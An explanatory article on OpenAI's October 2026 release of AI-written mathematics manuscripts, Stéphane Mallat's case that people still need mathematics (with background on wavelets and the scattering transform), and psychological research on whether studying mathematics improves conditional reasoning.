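# Stéphane Mallat and other experts on the human role in mathematics after OpenAI's October 2026 release

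## What OpenAI released in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had written. They concern 372 problems or discoveries in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science, including some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had been asking for months what work such models would leave to people. According to Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, Stéphane Mallat, a French mathematician who received the 2025 Gold Medal of the national research centre CNRS, told the news agency AFP that mathematics would remain "absolutely central" because it allows people to think clearly. Other mathematicians have named more specific tasks, such as checking the new proofs and deciding which questions deserve an answer.

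### Proofs, open problems and some examples

A mathematical proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted assumptions to a statement and covers every case. Trying examples can't prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, because there are infinitely many pairs to check. The proof is short. Each odd number is an even number plus one, so the sum is two even numbers plus two, which is even. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Mathematicians often have a firm guess about the answer, called a conjecture, which can stay open for decades even though every known example fits it.

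The October release contains a proof that five colours are too few to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have long known that seven are enough, so the minimum is now either six or seven. The model also strengthened a known answer to a question from Karol Borsuk, who had asked whether one can always cut a bounded shape in *n*-dimensional space into *n* + 1 pieces that each have a smaller diameter than the whole. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed in 1993 that the answer is no in some spaces with very many dimensions, and later work brought the number of dimensions down to 64. The model proved that the answer is no even in nine dimensions, where some shape needs more than ten pieces.

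Other results are harder to picture but matter more to specialists. The longest-studied of them concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, between the real parts 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line in the middle. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along the edge, which narrows farther up the strip. The model proved in a 199-page manuscript that none of them has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8.

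*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) singles out one result from the release, on matrix multiplication, a basic operation of computing. The school method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows takes about *n*³ multiplications. Computer scientists want to know how far they can lower the exponent 3. It cannot fall below 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries. The model proved that the lowest possible exponent is at most 9/4. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the 372 families, the proof establishes this bound without constructing an algorithm, so it does not provide a faster method.

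The release also includes lighter items, such as a manuscript on how quickly a player can win a game related to noughts and crosses. To gauge the release's importance, Leech and two colleagues, who all publish at the research organisation Paradigm 3, compared it with a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics and found 90 of them in the release. AI systems drew up that ranking, so the count is a rough guide. They also judge at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

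### Why 719 is not a number of solved problems

OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and revise files in public, and sorted them into 372 result families, each about one problem or discovery. Adrien (2026) explains in *Une IA produit 719 démonstrations mathématiques inédites* that a family may hold several proofs, alternative methods or consequences of the same finding. On average, a family has nearly two manuscripts.

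Family 102, for example, concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is for computers to find even approximately good solutions to certain puzzles. One manuscript proves the conjecture. Others in the family use separate, direct arguments to prove limits for particular tasks, such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A reader who counts manuscripts will count this one advance several times. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science but only 40 families, and 50 papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, in 37 families.

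OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, about a day after the release, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This left 719 manuscripts and did not change the number of families. On 11 October, Adrien reported that the repository contained 719 manuscripts in 372 families.

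AFP's dispatch, which quoted Mallat, reported "solutions to 719 previously unsolved problems", but 719 is the number of manuscripts. The manuscripts address 372 problems, not all of which the model settled completely.

### How many problems the model solved

OpenAI said the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, according to Scientific American, as relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that about 63% of the 372 families, or roughly 234, solve their problem in full. Another 27%, or about 100, settle special cases, for example by proving the statement under an extra condition or in only some dimensions. The remaining tenth presumably make other kinds of progress, such as a better bound on a number whose exact value is still unknown.

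Leech and colleagues also report that 78 of the families (21%) are counterexamples. This figure comes from a different division of the same 372 families, which is why the three percentages add up to more than 100. A counterexample is a single object that breaks a general claim, like Borsuk's shape in nine dimensions, and one is enough to refute a conjecture. Leech and colleagues contrast the counterexamples with the other four fifths of the release, where the model had to prove or disprove a statement by a general argument. At most a fifth of the release could therefore have come from merely searching through many candidates until one broke the rule, and even there the model had to prove that the object it found was an exception.

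OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, a number that Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) also reports. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced a publishable result for 372 of them, or 9.3%. For full solutions alone, the rate is closer to 6%. Both percentages are approximate, because 4,000 is a round number and a family can contain answers to related questions that nobody had given the model.

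Leech and colleagues note that 372 out of 4,000 falls short of the 45% success rate OpenAI had reported earlier. The difference doesn't show that the model had become worse or that the earlier figure was inflated, because a success rate depends on which problems were chosen, what counts as a success and how much computing went into each attempt. The summary that opens their essay gives the 45% without any of these details. The same model would have a much higher success rate on a short list of problems that looked within reach than on 4,000 problems from all over mathematics. The amount of computing per attempt may also have differed, since the summary mentions earlier work with swarms of 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps on their own).

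### What the results cost

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt (a user's written instruction to a model) given to a single agent. So in most cases nobody steered the work after the initial prompt.

OpenAI reported in its 6 October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the more expensive version of the chatbot that computes for longer before it answers. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would cost 100 to 1,000 dollars per result. OpenAI notes in the repository that the theorem on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing than average.

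The three-hour average also covers only the results, and for every result there were nearly ten problems on which the model produced none. If it spent three hours on each of those too, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family in the release, and the price per result rises to between about 1,000 and 11,000 dollars. This is a guess, since a failed attempt may run longer than a successful one or stop much sooner. Even 11,000 dollars is far less than the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on one such problem.

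### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

Anyone can download the manuscripts. OpenAI added versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues put the share of problems with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI also published statistics on the problems attempted and estimates of the computing used. Before the release, it consulted AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, on how to present the results.

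OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model reached its proofs. Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs, fewer than 3% of the families, and only those ten have a summary of the model's reasoning. They also object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because a trace would record what the model did step by step, and the summaries are compressed accounts written afterwards. OpenAI did not release the model itself. It wrote that it was working to do so responsibly, and gave no date.

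Mathematicians don't need to know how a proof was produced to judge whether it is correct. They can read the manuscript or have a computer check the Lean version. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment by giving the model the same problem ten times to see how often it succeeds. For most results, they also cannot tell how much help the prompt contained. A prompt that suggests a method leaves the model less to find than one that only states the problem. Claims about what the model can do without people therefore rest largely on OpenAI's description.

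### The earlier results of 2026

The October release was OpenAI's fourth large announcement in mathematics within five months. In May the company published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The problem was 80 years old, and the disproof came from a general-purpose reasoning model not designed for mathematics, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. At the start of August OpenAI published ten more results, on subjects such as the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions. People prepared the manuscripts together with the model, and all ten results had a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company said finding the solutions cost roughly 2,000 dollars. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, but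 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read it as the cost of each and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI then announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September, the date given in the references of *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. Four weeks later, in October, the company published results on 372 problems and was more open about how many problems it had failed to solve. Fewer than half of the October results had a complete Lean proof, compared with all ten in August.

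### The work that remains for people

OpenAI released so many results on one day that the people who can read the proofs are short of time to do so. Xie notes that some manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages. OpenAI warns in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", so somebody has to check the proofs that no computer has checked. Where a Lean version exists, a person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Even a correct proof may be one that no human understands yet, and mathematicians would have to study it and explain it to others before they could use its ideas. Someone also has to choose what to ask next, as whoever drew up the 4,000 problems did in October. Mathematicians have also begun to set rules for how companies publish such work and who gets credit for it. Mallat starts from the more basic question of why anyone should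 still learn mathematics when a machine can produce the proofs.

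## Mallat's case that mathematics remains necessary

Stéphane Mallat has spent much of his career studying why methods for processing images and sounds work. According to CNRS's *Between mathematics and computer science* (2025), the press release on his Gold Medal, he went from the École Polytechnique to a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1988, then to a professorship in New York, and has held the Data Science chair at the Collège de France in Paris since 2017. He also has a research post at the Flatiron Institute in the United States, according to the Simons Foundation's *CCM Distinguished Research Scientist Stéphane Mallat Awarded CNRS Gold Medal* (2025). CNRS created the medal in 1954, and Mallat is the sixth mathematician to receive it, as the Fondation Sciences Mathématiques de Paris' *Stéphane Mallat, gold medal of the CNRS* notes.

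### Wavelets and JPEG 2000

A digital photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of a million numbers. Mallat's doctoral supervisor, the computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy, suggested that he extract information from such images by changing their resolution. He came to use wavelets, which are curves that oscillate over a short stretch and then die away. The mathematician Yves Meyer had shown that adding up wavelets of a particular kind can produce any complicated curve, and wanted to know whether other kinds could do it with fewer pieces. CNRS News' *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (2025) recounts how Mallat solved this problem with the idea, from image processing, that wavelets are the details that turn a blurred image into a sharper one, step by step.

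The simplest version uses only averages and differences. Take a row of eight pixels with brightness values 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 20 and 20. Averaging them in pairs gives a blurred row of 100, 100, 100 and 20, and the differences within the pairs are all 0. Repeating the step on the blurred row gives 100 and 60, with differences of 0 and 80, and a last step gives 80, with a difference of 40. The final average and the seven differences are enough to rebuild the original row exactly, yet only three of these eight numbers are nonzero. Most photographs have large even areas and relatively few sharp edges, so most of their differences are close to zero and take little memory to store.

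Mallat worked out a general theory of such steps and a fast algorithm for computing them. JPEG 2000, a standard format for compressing images, relies on this work, as do medical, meteorological and astronomical databases. In 2001 he founded Let It Wave, a company that made chips for high-definition video based on related ideas. He led it until 2007 and then went back to research.

### The scattering transform

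In 2008 Mallat learned of Yann LeCun's results with deep neural networks, programs that pass an image through many layers of simple calculations. During training, such a network receives millions of images, each labeled with, for example, the animal it shows, and adjusts its internal numbers to make fewer mistakes. It can then name the animals in new images. Anyone can measure how often it is right, but Mallat wanted to know why. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, list basic questions that engineers were then settling mostly by trial and error, such as why a network needs several layers and how many it needs. To answer these questions, they used the scattering transform, a network that Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, had made simple enough for proofs.

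The transform turns an image into a list of numbers that describes it. A handwritten 3 remains a 3 when it moves slightly to the left, so the description should not depend on its exact position. Handwriting also varies in shape, and a slightly stretched 3 should get nearly the same description as a neat one. But the description must not ignore all changes of shape, because a series of small changes could turn a 1 into a 7. Bruna and Mallat therefore require that a small change of shape cause only a small change in the description.

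The computation has four steps:

1. The computer slides wavelets of several sizes and orientations across the image. At each position it multiplies the wavelet by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The result is large where the image varies at the wavelet's own scale and in its direction.
2. It keeps the size of each result and drops the sign. (The wavelets use complex numbers, so strictly speaking it drops the phase.) Otherwise the positive and negative results would cancel out in the next step.
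3. It averages the sizes over a window of a chosen width. A shift much smaller than the window then makes hardly any difference.
4. Averaging loses the finer variations. To recover them, the computer applies the wavelets again to the sizes from before the averaging, drops the signs and averages once more. It can repeat this for as many rounds as necessary.

The formula for two rounds is | |*x* ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ. Here *x* is the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ is the averaging window, the star means sliding and adding, and the vertical bars mean taking the size. Each round corresponds to one layer of a neural network.

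The result is stable under small stretches because it relies on wavelets rather than an older method, the Fourier transform. The Fourier transform breaks an image into regular waves that run across the whole picture. The strengths of these waves stay the same when the image shifts, but not when it stretches. If an image grows by 1%, a coarse pattern with 10 oscillations across a given width now has about 9.9, and a fine pattern with 1,000 has about 990. The fine pattern's strength now appears ten places away in the list of frequencies, so two nearly identical images get very different descriptions. A wavelet responds to a band of frequencies that widens in proportion to the frequency. The move from 1,000 to 990 stays well inside the band, so the response barely changes. Taking sizes and averaging cannot undo this stability, because neither operation makes two images more different.

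Mallat proved a limit on the change that holds for every image of finite extent and not just for a set of test images. Suppose that a smooth, moderate deformation moves each point of the image *x* by a distance τ, which may vary from point to point. With *m* rounds and a window of width *w*, the descriptions before and after differ by at most

*C* · *m* · ‖*x*‖ · (max |τ| / *w* + max |∇τ|),

plus a term that is negligible for smooth deformations. *C* is a constant, ‖*x*‖ is the overall strength of the image, and ∇τ measures how much the movement differs between neighbouring points, which is the amount of local stretching. If the whole image shifts by 4 pixels, nothing stretches, and with a window of 64 pixels the bracket equals 4/64, or 1/16. A wider window reduces this further. As *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015) notes, shifts cease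 to matter completely only in the limit of ever larger windows, however many layers the network has.

The analysis also explains how many layers a network of this kind needs. It needs more than one because averaging discards detail that later layers recover. Bruna and Mallat illustrate this with two textures that have the same Fourier strengths but look very different. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the pair scores 1 after one layer and 5 after two. A few layers are enough, because three capture about 99% of the signal in ordinary photographs. The method matched the best results of its time on handwritten digits and textures. According to *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014), small deformations change the description in such a simple way that an ordinary classifier can correct for them.

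Mallat's theorem applies to wavelets that a person fixed in advance, whereas a trained network learns its own filters. Mallat told CNRS News in 2025 that scientists still poorly understand what the deep layers of such networks do. He has since lectured on the mathematics of programs that generate data, at a workshop described in SOMMa's *Mathematics and machine learning Barcelona workshop brings disciplines together*. The scattering transform therefore explains part of why neural networks recognise images, but not how OpenAI's model finds proofs. It is still a good example of what Mallat means by understanding. A test can show that a program reads 99 digits out of 100 correctly, while the theorem gives a reason to expect that it will also read untested handwriting.

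### What Mallat told AFP in October 2026

In an AFP dispatch from the week of 12 October 2026, the week after OpenAI's release, Mallat acknowledged that the recent results had been an emotional shock for mathematicians. In the version Japan Today carried, he then argued that mathematics "goes far beyond calculation: it's a way of thinking clearly", and that it helps people understand things.

He also said that mathematicians are needed as teachers, although AI will change teaching too. Many young people are already not very keen on mathematics, and Mallat fears that they will see AI replacing even researchers and ask, "so why should I bother?" He wants teachers and researchers to address that question because he thinks "it's completely false that we no longer need mathematicians".

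Mallat rejected a comparison with the arrival of tractors, which forced some farm labourers to find work in the cities and retrain. He called that a human tragedy, but he does not think mathematicians face the same fate, because someone who knows mathematics can do an enormous number of other things. François Charles, Cédric Villani and Hugo Duminil-Copin, mathematicians also quoted in the dispatch, are more concerned with research itself.

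### His book and his work in schools

Mallat published a short book, *Mathématiques de l'Intelligence pas si Artificielle* ("Mathematics of an intelligence that is not so artificial"), on 10 September 2026, four weeks before the October release. In its description of the book, CNRS Editions presents AI as the outcome of a long effort to understand information, knowledge and intelligence. The publisher accepts that AI is probably a break in how people work, and only the beginning of one, but stresses the continuity of the ideas behind it. Mallat tells this history partly through his own career, and the publisher emphasises that major advances come from people working together across disciplines and generations.

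Littéramath's review, *Mathématiques de l’intelligence pas si artificielle* (2026), recommends the book to readers from upper secondary school onwards. The reviewer says the book ends with a plea for teaching, a subject that interests Mallat so much that he has proposed long-running activities for secondary school classes. His project MathAData gives teachers material for covering the ordinary mathematics curriculum through problems from AI. Its 2025 challenge invited pupils to program a neural network using school mathematics. The Collège de France lists a 2025 lecture series on "re-enchanting" school mathematics. For older students and scientists, Mallat set up Challenge Data, an online platform where they compete to solve data problems from companies, laboratories and public bodies.

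Mallat explained the purpose of MathAData to CNRS News in September 2025. He said that AI brings advances, for example in medicine, but also risks to privacy and from military use. Governments cannot deal with these alone, so everyone has to adapt, which "requires understanding AI, and not mythologizing it". He also said that pupils are much more motivated when they discover that mathematics lies behind tools they use every day. He gave no figures for this, and pupils who enjoy a lesson more do not necessarily learn more mathematics or reason better afterwards. However, the project does show pupils who ask why they should bother a use for school mathematics that AI has made more relevant.

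### The premises and what they support

Mallat's brief replies to an AFP journalist do not separate the claim that people should learn mathematics from the claim that society needs professional mathematicians. A reader of news about AI proofs may also take him to mean that people must supervise AI-produced mathematics. These claims need different reasons, because a country could teach algebra to every child and employ nobody to prove new theorems, or it could train a small group of experts to check AI proofs while everyone else dropped the subject. The table lists Mallat's premises from both interviews and the conclusions they support.

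| Premise | Source | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics lets people think clearly and understand things. | Japan Today | People should learn mathematics. |
| People have to understand AI to benefit from it and avoid its dangers, and mathematics helps them do so. | CNRS News | People should learn mathematics. |
| Learners need teachers who know mathematics. | Japan Today | Society needs some mathematicians, at least as teachers. |
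| People who know mathematics can do many kinds of work. | Japan Today | Learning mathematics is useful for a career, and mathematicians who lose their work can find other jobs. |
| Mallat gives no premise about errors in AI proofs. | | He does not argue that people must supervise AI mathematics. |

None of the AFP quotations is about checking AI proofs. AFP mentions workshops to assess AI results, but in its own report on a new funding programme that it does not link to Mallat. More than a year before the October release, he told CNRS News that it was crucial to control and regulate AI, but he was talking about privacy and military uses. An argument for human supervision of AI mathematics would have to show that AI proofs contain mistakes that computers miss but people can find. Clear thinking would certainly help people do this work, but that does not show that anyone has to do it.

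Mallat also argues that mathematicians are needed, but his argument is weaker than his firm wording suggests. If people should learn mathematics, someone has to teach it, though he expects AI to change that work. Even if human teachers remain essential, a good schoolteacher doesn't have to be a researcher. The need for teaching therefore doesn't show that society needs people to discover new mathematics, which OpenAI's model has begun to do.

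The tractor comparison raises a similar difficulty. Mallat's reply is about what happens to the workers, and he has a point, since someone trained in mathematics can move into engineering, finance or data analysis more easily than a farm labourer could move into an office. But tractors also let farms produce food with far fewer people. AI could similarly lead to more theorems and fewer mathematicians, even if every mathematician who left found a good job. The skills that helped them find other work wouldn't give anyone a reason to keep them in research. His reply also depends on AI leaving enough mathematical work in those other occupations, and a model that can prove hard theorems may well take over some of that work too.

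Mallat's career suggests a better argument for research mathematicians than the ones AFP quotes. Before he could prove anything about the scattering transform, someone had to decide what a good description of an image should do. A description that ignored every change of shape would confuse a 1 with a 7, and one that varied greatly with every change would be useless for handwriting. The condition between these extremes came from thinking about what people want from image recognition. An AI system might now find the proof once someone had stated the condition. Choosing such conditions is a part of research distinct from proving theorems, though this example does not show that only people can do it.

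The case for learning mathematics is the strongest of the three, and it does not depend on what AI can do. Mallat worries about pupils who reason that AI will replace even researchers, so they need not bother with the subject. He answers that AI does not make mathematicians unnecessary, but he could have conceded that it does, because most pupils never become researchers. Algebra would be just as useful to a future nurse or electrician if universities stopped paying people to prove theorems. The pupils' reasoning applies only to the few who would study mathematics to do research.

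"A way of thinking clearly" can mean two things, however. It can mean that mathematics is clear thinking about numbers, shapes and patterns, in which case a pupil may fairly ask why learning it matters when a machine can handle those subjects. It can also mean that learning mathematics helps people think more clearly about other things, such as a contract, a medical risk or a political argument. Experiments can test this second claim. If true, it would be a good reason for everyone to study mathematics, unless the same hours spent on statistics, programming or philosophy would help more.

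## Whether learning mathematics improves reasoning

If mathematics is a way of thinking clearly, as Mallat told AFP, people who have studied it should also reason better about other things. Psychologists call it transfer when training in one kind of thinking improves another. The belief that mathematics transfers goes back at least to Plato, who wrote that training in arithmetic makes even slow pupils quicker at other subjects. It still influences education policy. In *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, Attridge and Inglis (2013) cite the claim, from a report to the British government, that mathematics "disciplines the mind". They knew of no strong evidence for this when they began their own study.

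### Transfer and selection

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The trainees improved less at estimating the areas of other shapes, although the two tasks seem almost identical. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the tasks share parts. Addition helps with multiplication, for instance, because multiplying on paper includes adding.

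Harold Rugg found a similar pattern in a mathematical subject in 1916. He followed 326 engineering students at the University of Illinois through a 15-week course in descriptive geometry, which teaches how to draw solid objects accurately on paper. He compared them with 78 students from other colleges. The course improved scores on geometrical problems about four times as much as scores on problems without geometry. A third of the students showed no transfer.

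Transfer is also hard to measure because students choose their subjects. In a review of the book *Does Mathematical Study Develop Logical Thinking?*, Capaldi (2017) mentions that physics and mathematics students score highest among 29 disciplines on the entrance test for American law schools. Their courses may have taught them to reason, or they may have chosen those courses because they already reasoned well. According to Attridge and Inglis, British workers who studied mathematics after 16 earn 7–10% more at age 33 than people of similar ability and qualifications, but employers may be paying for the mathematics itself rather than for better reasoning.

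In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett illustrates selection with a slimming club. Of 138 people who joined, 81 were still attending after three months, and those 81 had lost an average of 9.7 pounds. This does not show that the club works, since members who were not losing weight may have left. A mathematics course can look effective for the same reason if the students who struggle drop out.

The best remedy would be to assign students to mathematics at random, but no school could do this with courses that decide university places. Researchers instead test mathematics students before and after a course and compare their progress with that of students taking another subject over the same period. This accounts for any lead the mathematics students had at the start, but it cannot rule out that they would have improved faster anyway.

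### One rule and four inferences

Most of the recent studies test conditional reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from a rule of the form "if A, then B". A typical question describes an imaginary card with one letter and one number. Participants must assume that a rule is true, such as "if the letter is K, then the number is 5", and then receive one more fact about the card. The table shows the four conclusions people commonly draw and the approximate share who draw each, as reported by Attridge and Inglis from earlier research.

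| Inference | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? | Share who draw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The letter is K. | The number is 5. | Yes | 100% |
| Denial of the antecedent | The letter is not K. | The number is not 5. | No | 55% |
| Affirmation of the consequent | The number is 5. | The letter is K. | No | 75% |
| Modus tollens | The number is not 5. | The letter is not K. | Yes | 60% |

A card with an M and a 5 refutes both invalid inferences. It satisfies the rule, which applies only to cards with a K, and it shows that a card can have a 5 without a K. Modus tollens is valid because every card with a K must have a 5, so a card without a 5 cannot have a K. It takes one more step of thought than modus ponens, and far fewer people accept it.

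People make the invalid inferences outside the laboratory too. Inglis and Simpson (2008), in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study*, give the example of a political party that warns, "if our opponents win, interest rates will rise". The party hopes voters will conclude that rates will not rise if it wins, but that conclusion does not follow.

### Thorndike's pupils and American undergraduates

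In 1924 Thorndike published the first large study of how school subjects affect intelligence test scores. He tested pupils before and after a year of school and compared the gains of those who had taken different combinations of subjects. According to Attridge and Inglis, French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small improvements, while the effects of arithmetic, geometry and algebra were barely above zero. Thorndike later repeated the study with 5,000 more pupils. When the two rounds were averaged, algebra, geometry and trigonometry came first, but only about 2 points ahead of physical training and a tenth of a point ahead of civics and economics. The pupils who already had the highest scores gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike thought certain subjects owed their reputation to the good thinkers who chose them.

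His test measured general intelligence, so it could have missed an improvement in one particular kind of reasoning. Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett looked for such improvements in 1990. They tested American undergraduates in the natural sciences, humanities, social sciences and psychology in their first year and again in their fourth. Students who had taken more mathematics courses tended to improve more in conditional reasoning. The correlation was 0.31, which means that the number of courses accounts for about a tenth of the differences in improvement. Among the natural science students, who took the most mathematics, the correlation was 0.66, which accounts for a little under half.

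These figures come from only four questions, all variants of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a version with the rule above, four cards show K, M, 5 and 8. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant must choose which cards to turn over to check whether the rule holds. The answer is K and 8, because only a K without a 5 could break the rule. Most people choose K alone, or K and 5. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* describes an earlier study by Matthew Inglis and Adrian Simpson, in which 13% of first-year mathematics students solved the puzzle under time pressure, compared with 4% of arts students.

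Some psychologists doubt that the puzzle measures conditional reasoning, since people may simply pick the cards that the rule mentions. In a well-known 1986 study, Patricia Cheng and colleagues found that about 40 hours of teaching in formal logic, which covered all four inferences, did not significantly improve students' performance on four such puzzles. Either logic lessons do not transfer or the puzzles did not measure what the students had learned.

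### A year of A-level mathematics

Inglis and Simpson gave 31 mathematics undergraduates and 34 arts undergraduates 32 direct questions about letters and numbers instead of the puzzle. The mathematicians accepted fewer invalid inferences than the arts students but did not accept significantly more valid ones. In a follow-up subtitled *Further evidence*, the researchers found that higher intelligence did not seem to explain the difference. The mathematicians' reasoning also stayed the same over their first year at university. They therefore had this advantage before they arrived, either because they had studied mathematics at school or because students who reason in this way are more likely to choose the subject.

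Attridge and Inglis tested these explanations on students aged 15 to 17, averaging 16 and a half. In England pupils can drop mathematics at 16, and those who continue their studies usually take A-levels, two-year courses in three or four subjects. They recruited 124 students from five schools and tested them at the start and end of the first year. Of the 82 who took both tests, 44 were studying mathematics and 38 were studying English literature and had dropped mathematics.

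Selection was visible from the start. The mathematics students solved an average of 9.6 out of 18 problems on an intelligence test, against 6.9 for the literature students, and they were less likely to fall for trick questions. But the two groups did not differ in conditional reasoning. A year later they did. The literature students had not changed significantly on any of the four inferences, while the mathematics students had changed on all of them:

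- They accepted modus ponens more often, by 0.41 standard deviations.
- They accepted denial of the antecedent less often, by 0.61.
- They accepted affirmation of the consequent less often, by 0.47.
- They also accepted modus tollens less often, by 0.45, although it is valid.

The first three changes are improvements, but the last is a decline. Overall, the mathematics students' reasoning moved closer to formal logic by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for intelligence, school grades and the trick questions. The difference did not come from lessons in logic either. Among 929 questions in A-level mathematics exams from 2009 to 2011, Attridge and Inglis found only one with an explicit "if … then" sentence.

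They think the pattern comes from the kind of deduction that school mathematics trains. A pupil who solves 2*x* + 3 = 11 assumes that the equation holds, then deduces 2*x* = 8 and *x* = 4. Each step reasons forward from an assumption, as in modus ponens. Pupils used to this may start to treat a rule as irrelevant whenever its first half isn't given. They rightly answer that nothing follows when they learn that the letter is not K or that the number is 5, but they wrongly give the same answer when they learn that the number is not 5. Modus tollens becomes routine only with proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a claim and shows that this is impossible. The A-level students had not learned to write such proofs.

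The study is weakened by uneven dropout. Of the 77 mathematics students who took the first test, 33 (43%) missed the second, compared with 9 of the 47 literature students (19%). Most of those who missed it had moved school or changed courses. Their first scores were no different from those of the students who stayed, but students who give up mathematics may be the ones who would have gained least from it. Attridge and Inglis also warn that, because all their participants had chosen their subject, making everyone study mathematics until 18 might not have the same effect.

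Matthew Inglis and Nina Attridge extended this work in their 2016 book, adding more British studies and following students of higher- and lower-level mathematics in Cyprus. Capaldi, a mathematician, finds convincing evidence there that studying mathematics helps people reject invalid inferences, and thinks Inglis and Attridge mostly succeed in showing that selection is not the whole explanation. The failure with modus tollens appeared again.

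Few of the participants in the book had taken proof-based courses, which Capaldi had expected to be the main source of any benefit. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* covers a wider range of people, from students on introductory courses to academics. Its more advanced groups had much more practice with rigorous arguments, and the researchers conclude that the link between such practice and reasoning deserves investigation. But they compared different people at one point in time. Academics have passed through many more rounds of selection than students in a first course, so better results among academics would be weak evidence that learning proofs improves reasoning.

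### Students who stop mathematics at 16

Neuroscientists have used the same British choice of subjects to look for effects on the brain. Zacharopoulos, Sella and Cohen Kadosh (2021), in *The impact of a lack of mathematical education on brain development*, scanned 87 A-level students, 49 of whom were studying mathematics. They measured GABA, a chemical that dampens nerve cell activity, in a region at the front of the brain involved in reasoning and learning. The students not studying mathematics had less GABA there on average.

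The researchers scanned 42 younger pupils, about 14 years old, to find out whether this difference existed before A-levels. Half of the pupils planned to drop mathematics, and GABA levels did not distinguish them from the rest. About 19 months after the first scans, 39 participants took mathematics tests again. Those who started with more GABA did better on mathematical problems than their earlier scores predicted, but not on plain calculation. Zacharopoulos and colleagues infer that continuing with mathematics changes the brain in a way that helps people learn more of it.

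The inference is plausible but rests on a comparison between different people. The analysis of the younger pupils included only 36, so it could have missed a small existing difference. More importantly for Mallat's premise, the follow-up tested mathematics, not reasoning in general. The researchers did give the A-level students a general ability test that involved completing patterns of shapes, and those who took mathematics and those who didn't performed equally well. Zacharopoulos and colleagues leave open whether the difference in GABA affects logic or memory.

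### Abstract rules and everyday problems

The conditional tests use abstract letters and numbers so that nobody can answer from experience. But a pupil who will never become a mathematician needs to reason about rents, illnesses and elections, and the evidence that mathematics helps with this is weaker. Capaldi, citing the book by Inglis and Attridge, reports that the benefits of mathematics extend mainly to abstract tasks and not to the same kinds of question about realistic situations.

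Four experiments with adults in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) suggest a reason. The rule "if *x* is greater than 3, then *x*² is greater than 9" does not mean that *x* must be greater than 3 whenever *x*² is greater than 9. Anyone who thinks of −4 will see this. The participants brought up such examples without prompting when they reasoned about algebra. Those who knew more examples reasoned better, even after the researchers allowed for their general knowledge of algebra and their reasoning about everyday matters. Teaching people more examples also improved their reasoning about algebra.

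If people reject a bad inference by thinking of a counterexample, they need to know the subject well enough to find one. To doubt that a fee proves a late payment, for example, a tenant has to know that landlords may charge fees for other reasons, which algebra does not teach. On this account, transfer from mathematics to ordinary life should be limited, although the experiments dealt with algebra and did not test this directly.

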